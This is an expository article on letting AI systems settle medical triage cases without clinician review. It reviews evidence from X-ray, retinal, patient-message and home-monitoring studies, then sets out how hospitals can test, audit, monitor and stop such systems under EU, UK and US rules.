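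Differences in the threshold explain some of the remaining variation. In South Korea, 89% of X-rays were normal, but the AI cleared fewer than half of them because its developers had set it to flag anything doubtful.

The review's average of 42.3% is not a useful forecast for any one hospital. It is the plain mean of 12 data sets, not a weighted average as the review says, so a data set with 810 X-rays counts as much as one with 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of X-rays gives about 77%.

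The lower end of the range is probably wrong as well. The review lists a Danish study at 28.0%, but its counts show that the AI cleared 130 of 1,529 X-rays, or 8.5%. The 28.0% is the AI's specificity.

Across all the studies, pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its confidence interval of 53.0% to 99.7% is too wide to help with planning. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in five of the 11 studies and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice goes further than that rating supports.

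Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers describe only the Moscow study as large and conducted under real-world conditions. The Moscow study and the review have the same lead author. The Moscow counts include no false alarms among more than 260,000 flagged X-rays, which is hard to believe. They also imply that 45% of people having a preventive check had an abnormal X-ray, far above the 1% to 20% range mentioned earlier. This may be because the calculation treated every flagged X-ray as abnormal. The count of 290 misses is more informative, but it depends on the radiologists' reports used as the reference.

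In the Moscow study, automation cut costs by an estimated 43.7% over five months. The researchers also proposed running two independent AI products on each X-ray and resolving disagreements in the patient's favour, which would still save 40.4%. According to the review, this should completely remove clinically significant errors. That seems too optimistic, because both products can miss the same abnormality.

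Radiologists also miss abnormal X-rays. In the Danish study, the AI's sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' routine reports. But the AI achieved this by flagging more than nine in ten X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists little reading.

### Eye disease and a system licensed to act alone

In diabetic eye disease, high blood sugar damages the retina at the back of the eye. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised an AI called IDx-DR to diagnose it without a clinician. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, describe IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA cleared in any field of medicine. In its main trial, IDx-DR had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

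The AI therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would clear about 829 people, including 13 with the disease. These figures come from a trial before authorisation, so they do not measure how often the product has missed disease in ordinary clinics since then.

A Korean simulation shows that results can differ between diseases in the same photograph. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested software from VUNO on 6,904 photographs from one Seoul hospital. VUNO employs the first author. Three retina specialists had read every photograph. In the simulated workflow, the AI closed the cases it called negative and a specialist read the rest.

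The researchers compared each specialist with the other two and left out photographs on which those two disagreed. The published rates make it possible to work out how many photographs the AI would have cleared although all three specialists had found the disease:

| Disease | Photographs still needing a specialist | Diseased photographs the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 7–8% | 15 of 417 |
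| Blocked retinal vein | 12% | 0 of 305 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 8 of 552 |

For diabetic eye disease, average sensitivity fell from 91.7% when specialists read everything to 88.4% with the AI. The developers had chosen each threshold on other data to reach 99% sensitivity, which would have meant about 4 misses in 417 photographs instead of the 15 that occurred.

The workload figures for single diseases are also too favourable, because a clinic has to check each photograph for all three diseases. When it does, specialists still read 28% to 30% of the photographs. Sensitivity for finding at least one of the three diseases fell from 91.2% to 90.4%. The study did not test the AI on other eye conditions such as glaucoma, so a photograph that is negative for these three diseases may still show something a specialist would have noticed.

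### Messages from patients

Triage of written messages has proved much harder to automate. Basu and colleagues collected 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians, who did not see any AI's answers, judged whether each message described a hazard, such as an overdose, a heart problem or a mental health crisis. They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%) and agreed well with one another.

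The researchers then tested 13 tools, from simple keyword rules to large language models, on the same messages. They required at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a tool to act without a physician, a standard based on the IDx-DR trial. No tool met it, and neither did any of 217 ways of combining the tools' votes or 156 ways of using one tool to check another. The best balance from a single tool was 59.4% sensitivity and 59.2% specificity.

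The language models had looked far better on 41 messages that physicians had written for testing:

| Model | Hazards found in scripted messages | Hazards found in real messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% |

Giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 similar past messages with the correct labels raised their sensitivity to 100% on the scripted messages but lowered it on the real ones. The real messages used simpler language and far more slang. The scripted hazards were probably also closer to textbook descriptions, and there were only 27 of them. A hospital that tested one of these models on scripted messages alone could have judged it safe.

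Basu and colleagues also looked for a tool that could close some messages and leave the rest to clinicians. A simple model based on word frequencies found 85.5% of hazards but sent about 73% of messages for review. Sending the same share at random would have found about 73% of hazards, only about 12 percentage points fewer. The model left 24 hazards among 542 unreviewed messages, or about 1 in 23. The researchers chose its threshold for review using its results on the test messages, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new messages.

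Their other design used disagreement between tools. The system would close a message if at most one of the 13 tools flagged it. It would have closed 244 messages, 10 of which described hazards. That rate of 4.1% was still half the rate among all messages, even though clinicians would have read the other 88%.

These patients visited the emergency department unusually often, about four times a year each, compared with about once a year for adults on Medicaid nationally. The tools also assessed each message alone, without asking a follow-up question. A system that could ask one might do better, but the study did not test this.

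### Readings from patients at home

Remote monitoring continually produces blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings, many of them harmless. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, an AI agent that looks up the patient's history, medicines and earlier readings before rating a new reading as emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue. The researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which built Sentinel. They ran it on past readings, so its ratings did not affect any patient's care.

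The test used 500 readings from 340 patients. Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and the majority rating served as the reference. The researchers dropped 33 readings on which all three clinicians gave different ratings. On the other 467, Sentinel under-triaged 38 (8.1%) and over-triaged 105 (22.5%). It identified 23 of 24 emergencies, and 92 of the 104 readings that needed action within a day.

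Sentinel had no option to defer, but the counts suggest that if a clinic let it close every reading it placed in the lower two categories, it would close 323 readings, including 12 that needed action within a day. Simple fixed limits would have closed 217, including 2 such readings. With Sentinel, clinicians would therefore review 106 fewer readings but miss 10 more that needed action within a day, or about 11 fewer reviews per additional miss. Sentinel has the better overall balance, with 52 false alarms compared with 148 for the fixed limits, but a clinic that cares most about missed deterioration might still prefer the fixed limits.

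The reference is also weak. All three clinicians agreed on only 42.8% of readings, and when clinicians rated the same reading again, they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. They typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading, using a summary someone else had prepared. Against a reference built from two other clinicians, individual clinicians recognised 60% of emergencies and Sentinel recognised 97.5%. This difference is promising, but it may partly reflect how quickly the clinicians worked.

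Two physicians later reviewed the 17 most extreme cases of over-triage and, after discussion, classed none as a clear error. They could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have influenced them. Nobody reviewed the 38 under-triaged readings in the same way, so the review could only improve Sentinel's record.

Here too, agreement between repeated runs might help decide which readings to send to a clinician. In a separate test, Sentinel rated each of 100 readings five times and gave the same rating every time for 83 of them. A clinic could send the other 17 to a clinician, although the study did not measure whether those were the ones Sentinel got wrong.

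### Why some specialties are easier to automate

The table compares the main results. "Settled alone" is the share of cases that no clinician would review.

| Setting | Autonomous stream | Settled alone | Missed | Reference or comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Netherlands | Simulated | 38% | 1 cancer that radiologists had found | Two radiologists |
| Mammograms, Aberdeen | None; AI as second reader, simulated | 0% (44% fewer readings) | 1 cancer that routine reading had found | Two readers, with a third for disagreements |
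| Mammograms, MASAI | None; real trial | 0% (44% fewer readings) | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women | Control group, with 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Chest X-rays, 11 studies | Mostly simulated | 15.0–99.8% as published | 2.2% of abnormal X-rays | Mainly radiologists' reports |
| Retinal photographs, Seoul | Simulated | 70–72% | 9.6% of diseased photographs, compared with 8.8% without AI | Two specialists who agreed |
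| Patient messages | Simulated | 27% | 24 of 165 hazards | Three physicians |
| Home readings | Simulated, with no deferral | 100% | 12 of 104 readings needing action within a day | Majority of three clinicians |

Automation looks easiest where most cases are normal, partly because there are more cases to clear and fewer chances to miss something. But a high share of normal cases doesn't guarantee good results. About 92% of the patient messages were harmless, and 89% of the South Korean X-rays were normal. The AI cleared 43% of those X-rays and missed 2.8% of the abnormal ones, while the best message screen cleared 27% and missed 14.5% of the hazards. Normal X-rays apparently look different enough from abnormal ones for software to separate them, but a dangerous message can look much like a harmless one.

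Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital and AI-assisted triage in emergency departments. Four of them gave a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults, which means the tools ranked patients well by risk. However, the studies often did not report results at the thresholds a hospital would use. Ashour and El-Banna estimated that there would be 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but they projected this from assumed thresholds and did not observe it in patients.

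The other advantage of screening is that the outcome eventually becomes known. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a cancer diagnosed between screenings may be one that screening missed. For messages and home readings, these studies could compare the AI only with clinicians' opinions. When three clinicians agree on fewer than half of the readings, a hospital cannot use their votes to show that an AI is wrong in only 1% of the cases it settles; the hospital would need to know what happened to the patients.

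## Testing the workflow before use and checking it afterwards

The 1.1% error rate in Zhang and colleagues' main simulation comes from 3 errors in 272 autonomous cases. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.2% (95% confidence interval, exact binomial method; the Wilson method used earlier gives a lower limit of 0.4%). A hospital whose AI settled 10,000 similar cases a year might therefore have anywhere from about 20 to more than 300 wrong diagnoses among them.

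### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n cases in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the AI had made no errors in its 272 cases, the limit would still have been 1.1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, a hospital needs about 3,000 autonomous cases without an error. At a coverage of 49.4%, it would have to test about 6,100 patients to get them. Every error found makes the required test longer:

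| Errors found | Autonomous cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Autonomous cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A good system can easily fail the strictest version of this test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 cases is only 22%. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger test. It should also fix the size in advance, because the limits in the table no longer hold if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough.

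The cases must also be independent. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 551 cases five times but counted 551 cases, not 2,755, because running one patient's case five times does not test the AI on five patients. Cases of each rare condition need to be counted separately. If only 60 of the 3,000 error-free cases were pulmonary embolisms, the upper limit on the error rate for that condition is 5%.

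### Choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another

A hospital can often get an autonomous stream with no errors in its test data by setting the threshold just above the highest-scoring error, whatever the AI's true error rate. Choosing the best of several thresholds has a milder form of the same problem, because part of that threshold's advantage over the others is luck that will not recur with new patients. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the same 551 cases they used to calculate the 1.1%, so that figure is probably a little optimistic as a forecast.

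The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. All the cases from one patient belong in the same set. Choosing the threshold on older cases and testing it on newer ones also helps, since the hospital will be using it on future patients. Before anyone opens the test set, the hospital should write down the threshold, the exclusions, the software version and the result that would count as a pass. If the system fails and the hospital adjusts the threshold, the next test requires new cases.

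### Local retrospective test

The first step before release is to run the AI on the hospital's own past cases. Cardoso and colleagues recommend a data set that covers the hospital's range of patients, scanners and diseases, partly because diseases vary by region. For example, the types of lung nodule that are common in one country may be less common in another. They also recommend testing the software under heavy load, since a very large image can exhaust the computer's memory.

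A retrospective test is cheap, and the hospital already has outcomes for many patients. It can show the local error rate, the effect of different thresholds and any large differences between groups of patients. Its main weakness is that old records are more complete than live ones. A record may include a scan report that arrived an hour after the AI would have had to decide, in which case the test will overstate how well the AI would have performed at the time.

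### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the AI processes new cases as they arrive. The software stores each answer and the stream the case would have entered, but clinicians see neither and still decide every case. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, this can test accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed, whether the hospital's data suit the software, and how the system fails. A fault like the one that kept almost 5,000 women's mammograms from the AI in Aberdeen should show up at this stage. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends that researchers test the system on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images spoiled by metal implants, before going further.

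In a workflow with deferral, silent running is the last stage at which a clinician independently decides every case the AI would have settled alone. Where the two disagree, another clinician can work out which decision was right. The hospital should also check a sample of the cases where they agree, because both can be wrong.

An NHS evaluation described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with the AI's outputs hidden. The team reviewed these outputs afterwards and used the findings to configure the software and prepare its safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

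Silent runs are often too short to detect rare errors. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one that lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions. The model predicted length of stay, but the number of admissions is a useful guide for triage. If an AI had handled half of them without human review and made no errors, the result would support only the claim that its error rate was below about 0.6%. At that pace, a hospital would need almost three years to collect 3,000 autonomous cases. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services deploy AI, cites a 2026 finding that no formal guidance exists for silent evaluation, so hospitals have to set the length and the pass mark themselves.

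Silent running cannot show how the AI changes clinicians' work, however long it lasts. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload and reporting time. The limitation applies even more to deferral, because during a silent run reviewers still see the easy cases, nobody reads a deferral notice, and the queue doesn't change. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, contrasts silent running with studies in which clinicians act on the output. Those studies can measure changes in decisions, delays and patients' outcomes.

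### A limited autonomous stream

The third step lets the AI decide a narrow group of cases on its own, such as one type of scan for which an error would probably do little harm. At first, a clinician should still check every one of these cases within a day. The AI's answer stands until then, so patients are exposed to some risk for up to a day. If the first 300 cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, and the hospital can start checking a smaller share.

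A period of limited use is the first chance to measure how accurate reviewers are when they see mostly difficult cases, and how long patients wait for a review. It also shows whether the AI's result reaches the right doctor and whether patients accept it. A few months of limited use will not reveal very rare errors, or missed cancers that take years to cause symptoms.

### Errors that nobody sees

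Once the daily checks end, reviewers still correct the AI's errors on deferred cases, but nobody records its errors on the cases it settles alone. Recorded errors could therefore fall simply because the AI defers fewer cases.

Random audit is the most direct remedy. The hospital draws autonomous cases at random and sends them to clinicians, who decide them without seeing the AI's answer. If the error rate is p and the auditors recognise every error, the chance of finding at least one in n cases is

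1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an AI settles 1,000 cases a month. If it gets 1% of them wrong, an audit of 50 cases has a 39% chance of finding an error, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. If auditors miss one error in five, they need to audit about 375 cases for the same 95% chance. Estimating an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 cases.

Auditing 300 cases every month would return almost a third of the AI's cases to clinicians. Spreading the 300 over three months would return only a tenth, but the hospital would learn of a problem later. Mixing the audit cases into the ordinary review queue keeps auditors from treating them as a formality. Audit cases should also reach the auditor quickly enough for a correction to help the patient. If the hospital wants to audit more of the cases just above the threshold, it should count the extra cases separately, because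 they are likely to contain more errors.

A major limitation of audit is that it cannot detect disease that the auditor also misses. The hospital can find some of these misses by matching every autonomous case with later admissions, laboratory results, cancer registrations and deaths, which also records actual harm. A missed appendicitis usually becomes obvious within days, while a missed breast cancer may take two years or more to appear. Some patients will go to another hospital, and some later diagnoses will be new illnesses that nobody could have found earlier. The hospital therefore needs a comparison, such as the rate of return visits among similar patients before it introduced the AI.

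Incident reports cost the least and can describe failures that nobody thought to look for. But someone must notice the harm, suspect the AI and know where to report it. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many UK clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the national system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, covers AI devices. A month without reports is weak evidence of safety. Reports also cannot give an error rate, so the hospital has to rely on the audit for that.

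### Drift in patients and in the model

Test results from before release can become outdated because a flu epidemic, a new clinic or a change in who refers patients can change the mix of cases. Cardoso and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of the AI's outputs, since a sudden shift may indicate a problem. Coverage and average scores are good early warnings because they are available every day. They cannot replace the audit, because in the liver cancer tests described earlier, accuracy fell while the share of cases the AI settled stayed the same.

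The software can also change. Jia and colleagues advise reviewing the routing rules after every update, and this applies to the scanner's software and the sentence encoder as well as to the main model. Zhang and colleagues give version stability as one reason to run a model on the hospital's own computers. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital needs a contract that forbids unannounced changes.

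A fixed set of old cases helps separate the two kinds of drift. The hospital reruns these few hundred cases every month and after each update. If their scores change by more than the normal variation between runs, the software has changed, since the cases are the same. If their scores stay stable but new patients' scores shift, the cause is probably the patients or their data.

### Drift in reviewers

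A reviewer's accuracy can change within a single shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Most learned deferral methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant, but Mou and colleagues let the routing rule depend on the time as well as the case. One version has a separate deferral rule for each point in the working period, and the other uses a neural network with a memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right.

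They tested both on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with a simulated radiologist. The simulated radiologist's accuracy fell during each day, recovered partly after a midday break and recovered less towards the end of the week. They based this pattern on a study of tired trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. The combined system's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, rose from 0.792 with ordinary learned deferral to about 0.837 with either new version. In a simulation of emergency patients, it rose from 0.774 to about 0.807. The system deferred more cases while the radiologist was fresh and handled more itself as the radiologist tired.

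The researchers also found gains when they replayed real people's answers in a simpler task, labelling everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three people, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. In the simulated version of this task, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

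Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse, but the system receives feedback only on cases it defers. If it rates a reviewer as unreliable and sends that person few cases, it cannot detect when the reviewer recovers. This is the reverse of the audit problem, in which the hospital cannot see the AI's errors because no clinician reviews them. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check whether the reviewer has recovered.

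No real clinicians took part, and the simulated radiologist's accuracy depended only on the time, not on the case's difficulty, but the basic reasoning is still sound. In the earlier worked example, review reduced errors only in groups of cases where the AI was wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. If a tired reviewer made twice as many new errors, that limit would rise to about 4.8%. But loosening the threshold every evening would leave more patients with unreviewed errors, and Mou and colleagues warn that it reduces human oversight just when the AI may be failing too. Measuring reviewers' accuracy by hour, then adding breaks or a second reviewer, seems a better first use of their result. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, so a hospital should restrict who sees them.

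### When to tighten the threshold or stop

Staff find it easier to stop an automated system if they have agreed in advance what should trigger a stop. The triggers below are for an invented hospital that accepts an autonomous error rate of 0.5% and audits 300 autonomous cases every three months.

| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One autonomous error that caused severe harm, or easily could have | Sends all cases of that kind to clinicians the same day, until it knows the cause |
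| 4 or 5 errors in an audit | Tightens the threshold and audits another 300 cases at once |
| 6 or more errors in an audit | Stops the autonomous stream |
| Coverage or scores outside the range seen in silent running for a week | Audits more cases and looks for a change in patients or data |
| A new version of any software that affects the score | Stops the autonomous stream until the new version passes a local test |
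| Urgent deferred patients waiting longer than the agreed limit | Calls in more reviewers and leaves the threshold alone |
| No audit results for a month | Stops the autonomous stream |

If the true rate is 0.5%, about 1 audit in 15 will find four or more errors by chance, and about 1 in 200 will find six or more. If the rate has risen to 2%, about 85% of audits will find four or more. A rise to 1% is harder to catch, because about two audits in three will find fewer than four errors, so the hospital should also look at several audits together.

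If the AI makes confident mistakes about one disease, excluding that disease from the autonomous stream works better than tightening the threshold. A clinician on duty should be able to send every case to review without waiting for a committee or the supplier, and the hospital needs enough reviewers to handle those cases. In the earlier queue example, 16 patients arrived each hour and one clinician could review 12, so stopping the AI without calling in a second reviewer would create a new danger, with the queue growing by four patients an hour.

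### Accepting the risk that remains

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer's senior management sets a policy on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer writes criteria into a plan before judging the results. After applying controls, the manufacturer compares each residual risk with those criteria. For a triage system, these risks might include a missed pulmonary embolism in the autonomous stream, an urgent patient left in the review queue and a reviewer who misreads a deferral notice. If a risk is still too high and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer can accept it only if the benefits of the intended use outweigh it.

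The standard then requires a separate judgement about all the residual risks together. Suppose the limit for serious harm from any one cause is 3 patients in 10,000, and five causes each harm 2 in 10,000. Each risk is within the limit, but the total is 10 in 10,000. If current care seriously harms 8 in 10,000 through missed or late diagnoses, the new workflow is worse. The manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks and reconsider its conclusions when information from actual use contradicts them.

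Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the workflow is compared with. IDx-DR, for example, missed about one in eight patients with diabetic eye disease. Using it may leave a patient worse off if they could have seen an excellent specialist, but it benefits one who would otherwise have had no eye examination. For most hospitals, the fair comparator is current care, including errors, delays and the patients who give up waiting. Comparison with the best reader in the department sets too high a standard if most patients never see that person. "No care" is a fair comparator only where patients would otherwise go without, and a hospital should not use it to justify a shortage that it could fix by hiring.

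The manufacturer approves the product for its stated use, but the hospital has to approve using it with its own patients, threshold, reviewers and queue. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health IT to prepare a safety case, with a clinician serving as clinical safety officer. It would be sensible for the medical director and the head of the department that reviews deferred cases to sign as well, since they control the staff the safety case depends on. Each sign-off should include a review date and the software version and threshold it covers.

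A signature does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. In each group that responded to a UK consultation, between 77% and 88% thought current liability law was inadequate or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*.

### Duties in the European Union

Software that diagnoses patients in the EU already needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation, and its manufacturer must monitor it in use and report serious incidents. For "high-risk" AI devices, the AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after release. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI device is automatically high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, which they do for most diagnostic software.

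The EU has postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The regulation moves the date for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety laws, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* confirms. Medical devices belong to this group, and Taylor Wessing gives their previous date as 2 August 2027.

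Most autonomous triage software will therefore have until August 2028. However, Annex III also lists systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A hospital or developer with an emergency product should plan for the December 2027 date while taking legal advice on whether it applies.

For human oversight, the Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop the system. It does not require a person to approve every case, so an autonomous stream is possible in principle. Hospitals that use a high-risk system will have their own duties, including following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

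The details may change again before 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where the device rules give equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

### Duties in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software that diagnoses patients must meet the medical device regulations, and no separate AI law covers it. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had more detailed duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), set up by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and devices, published its recommendations on 10 September. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) followed on 6 October. Burges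 Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the regulator accepted all 44 recommendations, with no immediate change in the law, and made stronger checks after release a priority.

Several of the proposals match the steps above. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* describes staged authorisation, which would let a product reach patients under controlled conditions while evidence accumulates. It also describes escalation when the product's performance declines. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* compares the supervised stage to a learner driver's L-plates, and reports that the regulator could withdraw approval from products that stop working well. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* says that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state who is responsible for each risk control.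 Hospitals can do this without waiting for legislation.

### Duties in the United States

The US category for triage software does not cover removing cases from the queue, so a manufacturer that wants its software to act without a clinician needs separate FDA authorisation for that use. IDx-DR has this kind of authorisation. After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

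A silent run can also trigger legal duties. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the ethics board that oversees such a study must decide whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, further requirements apply. The board must also see an assessment of bias between patient groups.

Hospitals should test AI devices locally even when the FDA has authorised them. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for severe infections, cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices had support from prospective clinical trials, and even fewer had clear results for different groups of patients or settings. A US hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer whether its trial tested the software acting alone, at what threshold, and on which patients.
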